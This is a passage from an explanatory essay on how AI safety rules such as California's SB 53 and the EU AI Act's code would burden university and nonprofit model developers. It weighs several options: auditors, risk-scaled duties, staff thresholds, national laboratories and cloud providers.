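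But universities have reason to be wary of government auditors. An agency that could inspect a professor's unpublished work might belong to the same government that decides on the professor's next grant, and political appointees want more power over those decisions. It would be safer for the state to pay an independent auditor, whom the developer would draw at random from an approved list. Either arrangement could be slow. According to the California Assembly's analysis, an earlier draft of SB 53 delayed its audit requirement for several years so that an auditing industry could develop. A public agency would be hiring from the same small pool of experts.

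Scaling duties to risk would help the nonprofit more than any of these. Suppose the law required only reports from a developer whose tests showed that its model was weaker than models anyone could already download. The nonprofit would then pay $120,000 for tests and $40,000 for reporting, or about 1% of its computing budget. Europe has moved some way towards this. Drafters of the EU code's safety chapter explain in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents* that they wrote it for only about 5 to 15 providers, because the act's definition of systemic risk mainly covers models that match or exceed the most advanced ones.

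This approach would cause uncertainty and delay because, as with any capability test, the lab would learn its duties late. It would have to protect the weights and keep money in reserve until the results were in. The tests alone would take about three months, and someone outside the lab would have to decide whether to accept them. A threshold based on staff numbers would be quicker to apply. Bommasani and colleagues mention American workplace safety rules that partly exempt businesses with ten or fewer employees from keeping certain injury records, but a limit of ten would not help either imagined project.

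The last option is to train the model at a facility that someone else has already secured. The federal government pays most of a national laboratory's costs in advance, and in fiscal 2022 it provided more than $1.5 billion to speed up facility upgrades at the Energy Department's laboratories, according to Attain Partners. A university project there could avoid much of the high programme's engineering bill. But it would have to compete for machine time, foreign students might need approval to take part, and the government would control the building where the weights were stored.

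A company's cloud is faster to access, and both imagined projects already rely on one to guard the chips. The provider could also run the monitoring and storage for a fee. The university or lab would keep the legal duties because it would still be the developer. Some of the largest cloud companies also sell their own AI models, so a group that planned to publish criticism of those models would depend on the company it was criticising.
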